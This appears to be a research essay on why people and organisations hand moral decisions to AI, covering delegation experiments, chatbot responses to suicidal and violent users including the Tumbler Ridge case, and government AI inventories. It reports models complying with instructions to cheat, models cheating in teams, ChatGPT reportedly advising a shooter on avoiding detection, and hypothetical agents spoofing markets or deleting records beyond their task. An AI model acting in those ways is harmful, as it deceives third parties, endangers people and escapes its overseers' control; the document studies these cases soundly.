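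Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, and a model would use the answers to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggested a personal version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own messages and medical records.

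Sim and colleagues tested a simpler system in Singapore. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told an AI agent about their preferences, then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The agent decided whether each person would want resuscitation in each situation. Participants agreed with it 86.7% of the time, which means they disagreed with ten decisions if the figure covers all 75.

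The agent's 87% and families' 68% aren't directly comparable, because the participants had told the agent what they wanted during the same session and no relative received the same briefing. The participants were also well enough to correct the agent, whereas in the hard cases the patient last discussed the subject ten years ago. Still, six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For people like them, the alternative to an agent may be a public guardian who has never met them.

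The main objection is that relying on a prediction based on similar people doesn't respect the patient as an individual. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compares it to convicting a defendant on group statistics alone. Suppose 70% of people with a certain illness would refuse resuscitation. A model that predicts refusal for all of them from the diagnosis alone is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the deciders in the review, but it is wrong about everyone in the other 30%. A family that knows the patient has some chance of noticing that she is an exception.

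Training a model on the patient's own words partly addresses this objection, though people rarely write about resuscitation. Asking for consent in advance seems better. Someone who is still well could choose to rely on a daughter, on a model, or on a daughter who sees the model's prediction before deciding. Following that choice would respect the patient even if the prediction was wrong.

Sim and colleagues cite research by Candrian and Scherer suggesting that people facing a possible loss are more willing to delegate to AI because they think it lacks selfish motives. The software may lack them, but a hospital or insurer could own it and might save money when a patient refuses treatment. If the model gives a 55% chance that a patient would refuse resuscitation, somebody still has to decide whether 55% is high enough to let her die. A hospital short of intensive-care beds shouldn't set that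 threshold.

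## Avoiding blame: experiments on delegating to AI

An official with no relatives bidding for a contract may still prefer not to choose the winner, because the losers will be angry with whoever did. Letting a program choose can make him feel less responsible, or look less responsible to others. Conitzer's list leaves this motive out, and deployers have reason not to admit to it. A hospital manager who wants to avoid blame for refusing treatment can truthfully say that the software is faster and cheaper. Since public documents are unlikely to show how common the motive is, the best evidence comes from experiments.

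### Rolling a die through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each 1 reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents. A report of ten sixes earned 60 cents.

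People in one group reported the numbers themselves. Three other groups had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which each group instructed in a different way.

| Method | What full cheating requires | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Reporting a 6 ten times | About 95% |
| Rules | Telling the program to report a 6 for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
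| Examples | Training the program on the one of three datasets in which every report is a 6 | About 50% |
| Goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" all the way to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program, and the results for those who did were very similar.

A person who cheats with rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1. With the dial, he asks only for profit, and the program works out which numbers to change. He gets the money without telling anyone to lie, and can claim that he didn't know what the program would do. Köbis and colleagues cite a rental-pricing algorithm, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing. An insurer could similarly build its claims software to maximise savings without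 ever naming a patient who should go untreated.

The 15% figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may also have picked a middle setting as a compromise, without realising that it meant false reports. These explanations are less likely for the result with examples. When the researchers showed the three datasets to a separate group, the most common prediction of what the program would do was correct for each one, yet about half of the original participants chose a dataset with false reports.

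Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because a quarter of the participants cheated even when they had to write explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. About half chose to use the program whichever method they had, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the instructions were vague. A vague goal therefore led to more cheating among people who delegated, without leading more people to delegate. This is evidence against blame avoidance as a reason for delegating, at least when the stakes are a few cents.

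### An agent that doesn't refuse

A boss who wants someone else to lie normally has to find a willing employee. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model, and asked both for about the same amount of cheating. About half of the human agents refused to carry out instructions to cheat fully, even though they could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

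The researchers then repeated the test with money that participants had earned by sorting numbers, taxing declared income at 35% and giving the tax to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted a human agent to declare. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models complied with roughly 60% to 95%.

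The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's message forbidding the specific lie, but the researchers acknowledge that someone who wants a lie is unlikely to add that sentence. Despite a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still mostly complied in the die-roll task.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that a subordinate carries out without moral scrutiny. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone includes anything that the safety filters and system instructions don't block. They want AI agents to recognise when a request that looks safe is ambiguous enough to question or to pass to a person for confirmation.

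The models that Köbis and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones differ widely. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) tested seven models in teams. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. The other four cheated in 78% to 100% of cases when a teammate stayed silent. The experiment didn't test whether models obey a dishonest person, so it can't confirm or overturn the earlier compliance rates. But it does suggest that someone who wants a compliant model could compare several to find one. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest agents more often when the agents were machines.

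### Accepting a delay to involve ChatGPT

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman used a dictator game, in which one player divides $10 with another who has no say. The first player could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for the payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35% of players did it. These players gave the recipient significantly less than the others did. A control version followed the same steps with an ordinary program in place of ChatGPT.

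Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation, that using the AI made it feel less bad to keep the money, fits these results well. Players who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it. Speed and cost can't explain the choice, since using ChatGPT took longer. Curiosity might explain why some people tried it, but not why they gave less. Players chose for themselves whether to involve the AI, but those with a generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to do so, so the lower transfers probably weren't due to the AI attracting selfish players.

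### A choice with nothing to gain

People may want to avoid responsibility even when they have no money to gain. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and online to choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A for seven children. The net was the default. Participants could delegate the choice, but would then never learn which charity got the money. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

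In the first study, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for another participant. Most people still decided for themselves, but the preference for the AI is surprising because surveys usually find that people don't want machines making moral decisions.

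If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more when the choice has real consequences. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% when the donation was hypothetical to 29.7% when it was real, but delegation to a human unexpectedly fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech suggest people may feel that if a human has to decide, they should do it themselves.

Participants also rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate a real donation to the AI gave it 2.81 on average, compared with 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a human, the average was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had assigned everyone at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions. Some people seem to have thought better of the AI when they could use it to escape a real decision, a form of self-serving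 bias. The effect is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale.

The reasons people gave in the first study complicate this explanation. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wanted to hand over responsibility, about the same number as among those who delegated to a person (12 of 27). More people chose the AI largely because 30 expected it to make a better decision, a reason only one person gave for choosing a human. Hüholt and Szech interpret this belief as a convenient justification. It may also have been sincere, though participants had been told nothing about the AI's quality. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

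Both explanations can be true of the same person. Someone who is glad to avoid a hard choice may also sincerely believe that the machine is better at making it, and will then give one of Conitzer's reasons when asked. Avoidance is also a problem for human review, because a person who delegated a decision to avoid facing it has little wish to examine it afterwards.

### Does the blame move?

Other people don't necessarily accept the excuse. In Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, evaluators could spend some of their own money to punish real people who had acted selfishly. They were more lenient towards people who had received selfish advice than towards those who had received none. The punishment was no different whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but evaluators considered people who had followed an AI more responsible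 for what they did.

Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment by Feier and colleagues with a different result. People who had delegated a task that turned out badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine. The results may differ because the person in the newer experiment only took advice and still made the choice. If so, handing over the whole decision would protect someone better than consulting a chatbot.

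In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. They held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, which is the opposite of what someone trying to avoid blame would hope for. The effect held even when they imagined themselves in the team. The researchers attribute it to a belief that the AI has less freedom to act differently. The studies weren't preregistered, and participants only imagined the mistake, which is much less painful than making one.

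Other results are mixed. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that people blamed AI and human decision makers similarly for bail decisions, but assigned the humans more of some other kinds of responsibility. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports Stuart and Kneer's finding that people were less willing to blame an AI for bad outcomes than for neutral ones, perhaps because a bad outcome makes them look for a human to blame. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites research in which people who read about AI failures attributed more wrongdoing to the AI and not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

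Some of the disagreement may depend on who is judging. Hüholt and Szech cite work by Dong and Bocian, who found that people hold an AI more responsible when they themselves did wrong with it than when someone else did. A manager who delegates could therefore feel less guilty while everyone else still blames him fully. Expecting that relief can lead him to delegate even if the public doesn't accept that the AI shares the blame.

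### The moral crumple zone

When people do look for a human to blame, they may pick one who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a wider failure in the same way. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives the example of a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation and may bear all the liability, even though the profession encourages deference to the software. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) gives a military example, the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Personnel were punished, but nobody higher up took responsibility for the combination of people and technology that led to the attack.

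The clinicians who review refusals for Medicare's vendors could end up in this position if a patient were harmed, since officials have promised that clinicians make the final decision. The Israeli officers who described approving targets in about 20 seconds are a harder case. If their account is accurate, other people set the pace and approved the use of the lists, but an officer who authorises a bombing still has some power and carries some of the blame.

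Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible overseers feel when they have little control. In their simulation, 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants saw six possible actions each time, but for some of them the software blocked all except four, two or one. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash. People left with a single action felt less responsible than the rest but didn't hold the developer any more responsible, so in their own judgment some of the responsibility fell on no one.

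People with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might therefore be tempted to add a choice that isn't real. An overseer who can press "approve" or "reject" but has no time to read the file may feel responsible, and will look it to others. This gives a deployer who wants to avoid blame a reason to keep a human reviewer alongside the machine, even if the reviewer doesn't improve safety.

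### From individuals to organisations

Most of these experiments involved small sums and people recruited online. Cheating fully on the die rolls earned an extra 25 cents, and higher stakes, such as a large bonus or a serious injury to someone else, could change behaviour in either direction. The results also don't show that people generally want to delegate, since in both the die-roll and the tax study, 74% of those who had tried delegating to humans and machines said they would rather do the task themselves in future. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people acted less selfishly when they delegated, in a type of game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough.

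Findings about individuals may not apply to organisations. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) predicts that corporations will want to offload responsibility onto AI, but this is a prediction rather than a finding. The closest evidence comes from Freisinger and Schneider's experiment on a fictional layoff decision, as summarised by Hüholt and Szech. In interviews, relief from the burden of responsibility was the main reason for delegating to AI. However, people deciding for themselves were keener to delegate than people deciding for others, as managers usually do. Leib and colleagues also cite research by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advice to algorithmic advice.

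Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and a written objective is harder to deny than a spoken hint. An organisation that wants to avoid blame therefore has to keep it unclear who chose the objective. A rough test for this motive is to ask the deployer to name the person who answers for what the system maximises. Naming someone adds almost no delay or expense, so an organisation that automated only for speed or money should be able to do it easily. A refusal would be a reason to doubt that those were the only motives, but it wouldn't prove that the organisation was avoiding blame, since its lawyers might advise silence anyway.

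## Decisions nobody assigned: chatbots and users in danger

People who hand a choice to a machine to escape blame know there is a choice to make, but companies could release general chatbots without ever deciding that a machine should counsel suicidal people. They were selling help with emails, homework and code, and users started those conversations themselves. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes people asking a chatbot about a failing relationship or an ethical dilemma when ten years ago they might have turned to a friend or their own conscience. The users may have a motive from Conitzer's list, such as cost, since a chatbot is cheaper than a therapist, but the company needs no motive for its chatbot to end up in this role.

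Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common medicine is dangerous. A parent whose toddler has just swallowed some pills needs a quick and exact answer, but the same answer could help a suicidal person die. The chatbot often can't tell which of them is typing, so any general way of responding trades off the interests of one against the other. The reply is therefore a moral decision, although nobody designed the product to make one.

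### How many people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. An estimated 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap. If the share showing suicidal signs stayed the same, every additional 100 million weekly users would add 150,000 people to that group.

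OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot because the conversations are so rare. Suppose the true share is 0.10% and the software finds all of these people, but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. The measured share would then be 0.15%, which is 50% higher than the true share. The estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out people who only hint at their plans. It also doesn't show that chatbots make anyone suicidal, because many people were in distress before chatbots existed.

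### Answer, refuse, urge help or alert someone

The system can answer the question, refuse it, urge the user to get help, or alert another person. Refusing keeps dangerous details from a suicidal user, but it may end the only conversation that person was willing to have. Suggesting a helpline has few drawbacks, although someone who has already called it may feel dismissed. An alert can bring help to a person who would never ask for it, but it also reveals something they said in private, perhaps to a relative they were afraid of.

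ChatGPT handles the first three itself. Separate software scans for danger, and employees review what it flags before OpenAI contacts anyone outside. Since autumn 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's may get an alert when there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) announced a similar option for adults, with alerts going to a trusted contact. This seems the least intrusive kind of alert, because users would choose the contact in advance, while they are well. However, a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, cited in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, found that the alerts for parents often came late or not at all.

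The replies have improved, at least on OpenAI's own tests. In a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders judged 91% of the October 2025 model's replies acceptable, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate for ordinary users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had acknowledged that safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that the software sometimes failed to block content because it rated it as less serious than it was.

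### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

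OpenAI's rule was to notify the police only of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it says the account didn't appear to meet this standard. In a statement covered in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it didn't report more readily because police who turn up unannounced can distress the account holder and because reports raise privacy concerns.

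People and software each made part of the decision:

| Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Replying to her messages | The language model |
| Flagging the account in June 2025 | Detection software |
| How much risk would justify calling the police | OpenAI, in its policy |
| Banning her without calling the police | OpenAI's staff |
| Failing to recognise her when she returned | Software meant to keep out banned users |

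The last row refers to a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the shooter, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

Automation bias can't explain the decision not to call the police, because the software had raised the alarm and the staff didn't act on it as fully as they could have. The extent of their disagreement is disputed. Families, survivors, the province and the school district have filed 41 lawsuits, and the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). The province's complaint alleges that the company's leaders rejected such a recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In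 School Shooting*. No court has ruled on either claim.

It is also uncertain whether a call would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and OpenAI's lawyers say none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Still, a report about gun violence would have given the police information they may not have had from those visits.

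The model's replies may have been a separate failure. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles, which report that ChatGPT praised a weapons-related device the shooter had made, suggested improvements to it, and advised her on how to avoid being flagged. If that is accurate, a lower threshold for calling the police would have addressed only part of the problem. Outsiders may soon be able to check the conversations themselves. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that most of those quoted in the lawsuits be made public, with instructions for making weapons blacked out, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

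### When to call the police

Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and that under the new ones it would have sent her messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026)). It also promised Canada's AI minister that it would set up a direct line to the country's police. The standard for alerting police is still an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user planning an attack may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

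OpenAI says it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by outcome. The number can't show whether the new criteria led to more reports or how many reports were justified.

An earlier report led to a conviction. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI told the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had claimed to own several guns, which a reviewer who reads only the chat can't check, and his lawyer later said he had none.

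Anthropic follows a similar procedure. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* describes a case in which Anthropic's software flagged a threat in a woman's entry, a human reviewer judged it credible and reported it, and the woman now faces a felony charge. The Florida law covers written threats made in a way that lets another person view them. She may not have expected anyone to read her diary, which would make her case much less clear-cut than a threat sent to a victim.

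The trade-off resembles the one over removing posts on social media, except that a report has only some chance of preventing the harm. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack someone, *H* the harm of the attack, *r* the chance that a report would prevent it, and *W* the harm of sending the police to an innocent person's home. Reporting does more good than harm when

*p* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

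If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit and a report would prevent one attack in ten, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 visits in borderline cases would be to people who were never going to hurt anyone. The formula also leaves out a harm that could be greater than that of the mistaken visits. If users learn that mentioning a dark thought can lead to a police visit, some of them will stop mentioning such thoughts, and the chatbot won't be able to urge them to get help.

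Finding the dangerous users is hard even with good software. Suppose 800 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and the software flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 720 dangerous users and about 800,000 harmless ones. Now suppose reviewers dismiss 99.9% of the harmless cases and recognise 80% of the dangerous ones. The police would receive 576 justified reports and about 800 mistaken ones. The figures are invented, but they show why companies need people to review flagged cases before they reach the police, and why even careful reviewers would report many harmless users.

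OpenAI argues in court that it had no duty to warn anyone, since neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison with therapists is imperfect, because a therapist knows the patient and the company sees only text from a stranger. But once its employees had read the messages and discussed calling the police, OpenAI was doing more than providing software. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology law, argues that the deeper failure is Parliament's, because it never set out what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. This seems right, because a private company is now choosing how many innocent people the police should visit to prevent one killing, whereas a legislature would at least have to defend its choice in public.

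### Fixed rules and trained judgement

ChatGPT replies within seconds, so nobody can review an answer before the user reads it. Developers have to settle the difficult choices in advance, through training and documents that describe how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The company sums up its principles as allowing users as much help and freedom as possible while limiting harm through "sensible defaults". In October 2025 it made some of its aims more explicit, including paying closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk and not affirming delusions. Two months later it added guidance for users under 18, according to *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025).

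In its equivalent, the constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers trained judgement to strict rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties. The companies differ less than this may suggest, because a model needs judgement to pay attention to indirect signs.

A fixed rule's main advantage is that users can't talk the model out of it as easily. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, so a user gains nothing by claiming to be a historian. The company can also test whether the model follows the rule, and critics can object to the rule itself. But real historians get less detail too. Limits on weapons information for teenagers similarly restrict adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers, although those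 adults can prove their age.

A model trained to use judgement can handle situations its developers wrote no rule for. A rule triggered by violent words would stop a crime novelist but miss someone who may be considering suicide and calmly asks how to write a will and find a new home for their dog. OpenAI says that some risks become visible only over a long conversation or several conversations, and a list of forbidden phrases would not detect those risks.

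Training a model to use judgement requires a standard, however, and experts don't fully agree on one. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If every reply were either good or bad, and each expert independently judged it correctly 85% of the time, two experts would agree in about 75% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). The figures could therefore reflect occasional mistakes by experts who are mostly right, or real disagreement about what a distressed person needs. If the disagreement is real, the developer has to choose whose view the model learns.

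Fixed rules seem better for the information a model must never give, and judgement for how it talks to someone in distress. The reported replies to Van Rootselaar suggest why judgement alone isn't enough, since a model that gradually goes along with a user can fail to recognise where the conversation is heading. Written rules can fail too, because the model has to learn to follow them and may not. Since the shooting, OpenAI has tightened the limits on what ChatGPT may say about violence and given its staff more discretion over when to call the police. That division is sensible because employees can spend an hour on a difficult case and ask a psychologist.

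### Agents and people outside the conversation

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as running programs or placing orders, without a person approving each one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades on financial markets. It could make money by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone fills them, which misleads other traders about demand. Its owner asked only for profit and may never have thought about this trick. When a program only gives advice, a person can make up for its lack of moral competence before anything happens, but nobody is in a position to do that when an agent works alone.

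The same thing can happen with more routine tasks. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill, and the agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for two years. Deleting the folder would lower the bill, but it might hold the only copy of another team's patient records. The agent has to weigh the patients' interests against a few dollars a month, although it was asked only to reduce storage costs.

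A suicidal user at least types something that software can learn to recognise. The patients whose records are in the folder never message the agent, so a filter on conversations can't protect them. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that agents in text-based games behaved more ethically when researchers added a model of morality or an ethical instruction to the prompt. This is encouraging, but a game describes the people an action would hurt, and a real folder may contain only a name and a date.

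The agent's developer could require it to ask a person before doing anything irreversible, but this works only if the agent recognises that an action is irreversible. Limiting its permissions is more dependable, because an agent that can't delete other teams' files doesn't have to judge whether they matter. However, somebody then has to go through the old folders by hand.

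## Which reasons make deployment most likely

OpenAI's software could come to counsel suicidal people without anyone at the company wanting it to, but in a hospital, court or ministry somebody usually has to approve software before it makes or shapes decisions. Governments' records of their own systems are one place to start finding out which motives most often lead to that approval.

### What agencies say they want

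The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects an inventory of AI uses across the US government. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks agencies to describe, in their own words, the problem each system is meant to solve and the benefits they expect. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the inventory leaves out military targeting.

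The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, 69% more than the year before. About half, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of the growth reflects only better reporting. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the total increase, but a spokeswoman said the agency's actual use of AI hadn't changed much (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

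Agencies label a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects things such as people's rights, safety or access to critical services. This label is the closest the inventory comes to counting moral decisions. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total.

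The real number is probably higher, because a system that strongly influences an official doesn't count if the agency thinks the official relies mainly on something else. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traced 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of these were no longer in the top category, and for most of them the agency gave either no reason or a stock sentence. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

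According to Brookings, many of the reported uses are meant to streamline operations and back-office work, while others support tasks such as benefits delivery, health care and law enforcement. Entries in Canada's federal register emphasised technical capabilities and efficiency but mostly left out human discretion and staff training, according to an earlier study cited by Das and colleagues.

UK government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool covered by a national transparency standard. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that some of these tools help officials decide who is eligible for benefits. It counted 59 records in May 2025, and by 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Nobody seems to have published a tally of the purposes given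 in the records. When the UK government released a batch of them in December 2024, it promoted the tools as a way to make quick and accurate decisions and cut backlogs.

"Efficiency" could refer to several of Conitzer's reasons. An office that uses software to process benefit claims may want to employ fewer people (cost), handle more claims (scale) or answer sooner (speed). The records are therefore much better evidence for these three motives as a group than for any ranking of them.

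### Stated purposes are not motives

OMB's form asks about "expected benefits and positive outcomes", so an official who hoped the software would take the blame for unpopular refusals is unlikely to write that down. Agencies also have a reason to claim efficiency whatever they really want, because the Trump administration, as FedScoop describes it, promotes AI in the name of efficiency. In the UK, departments write their own records. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that no regulator reviews these records and that departments face no penalties for failing to comply.

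A better guide to an organisation's motive is what it does when its stated purpose conflicts with its suspected one. If an agency says it bought a fraud detector to improve accuracy, and critics think it wanted the money, either motive would explain the purchase. But if the detector then accuses thousands of innocent people while bringing in repayments, an agency that cared mainly about accuracy would switch it off.

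*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly told people they had been overpaid benefits, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that made the harm clear. This suggests that recovering money mattered more than accuracy, although some officials may not have believed the critics. Contracts are also evidence of a government's reasons. Medicare's WISeR pilot pays vendors a share of what they save, so the government presumably wants savings.

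In 2020, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, found 61 cases of governments pausing or cancelling automated systems, most of them in North America. They concluded that agencies had been trying to become more efficient, cut costs and experiment, often while their budgets were shrinking. Experimenting isn't on Conitzer's list, but it can lead agencies to use a system before anyone has a firm reason to want it.

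### Why a rival has to follow

Competition can lead organisations to automate decisions that they would all prefer to leave to people. Suppose two health insurers, A and B, compete for the same employers, and both would rather have doctors decide which treatments to pay for, but a machine is cheaper. An insurer that switches alone can cut its prices and take customers from the other. If both switch, neither gains customers, they pass most of the savings on to the employers through lower prices, and both face lawsuits over wrongful refusals. The table shows invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with A's profit first.

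| | B keeps its doctors | B uses a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its doctors | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| A uses a machine | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps its doctors, A earns 13 by switching to the machine and 10 by keeping its own doctors. If B switches, A earns 7 by switching too and 4 by keeping its doctors. A earns more by switching in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore switch and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their doctors.

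Switching is worth 3 million to an insurer whatever the other does, so any penalty above 3 million would make both keep their doctors. That penalty could be a fine or lost business from customers who dislike machine decisions. The insurers might also keep their doctors without a penalty if each could see the other switch and would switch in response, though this is harder with 20 insurers than with two.

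The argument applies to speed when the slower side loses a lot. Two armies might both prefer officers to spend an hour on each target, but neither can see how long the other's officers take, so neither can trust the other to stay slow. The Pentagon makes a similar argument in its new targeting doctrine. A driverless car is different because it would have to brake by itself even if its maker had no competitors.

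Competition explains less about deployment in government offices, since a benefits office can't lose claimants to a cheaper one. The pressure there comes from the budget, when claims rise and the number of staff doesn't. This pressure is easier to relieve than competition, because a legislature can pay for more staff without waiting for other countries to do the same.

Competition does little to drive deployment when the reason is transparency or removing a personal stake. A county that publishes a fixed rule for bail doesn't take business from the next county. Defendants and honest bidders for public contracts would benefit, but they rarely choose the state's software. The judges and officials who would lose discretion are much better placed to resist. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits after risk scores became mandatory, and Diella, the AI system that Albania made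 a minister, doesn't seem to have awarded any contracts a year after its appointment.

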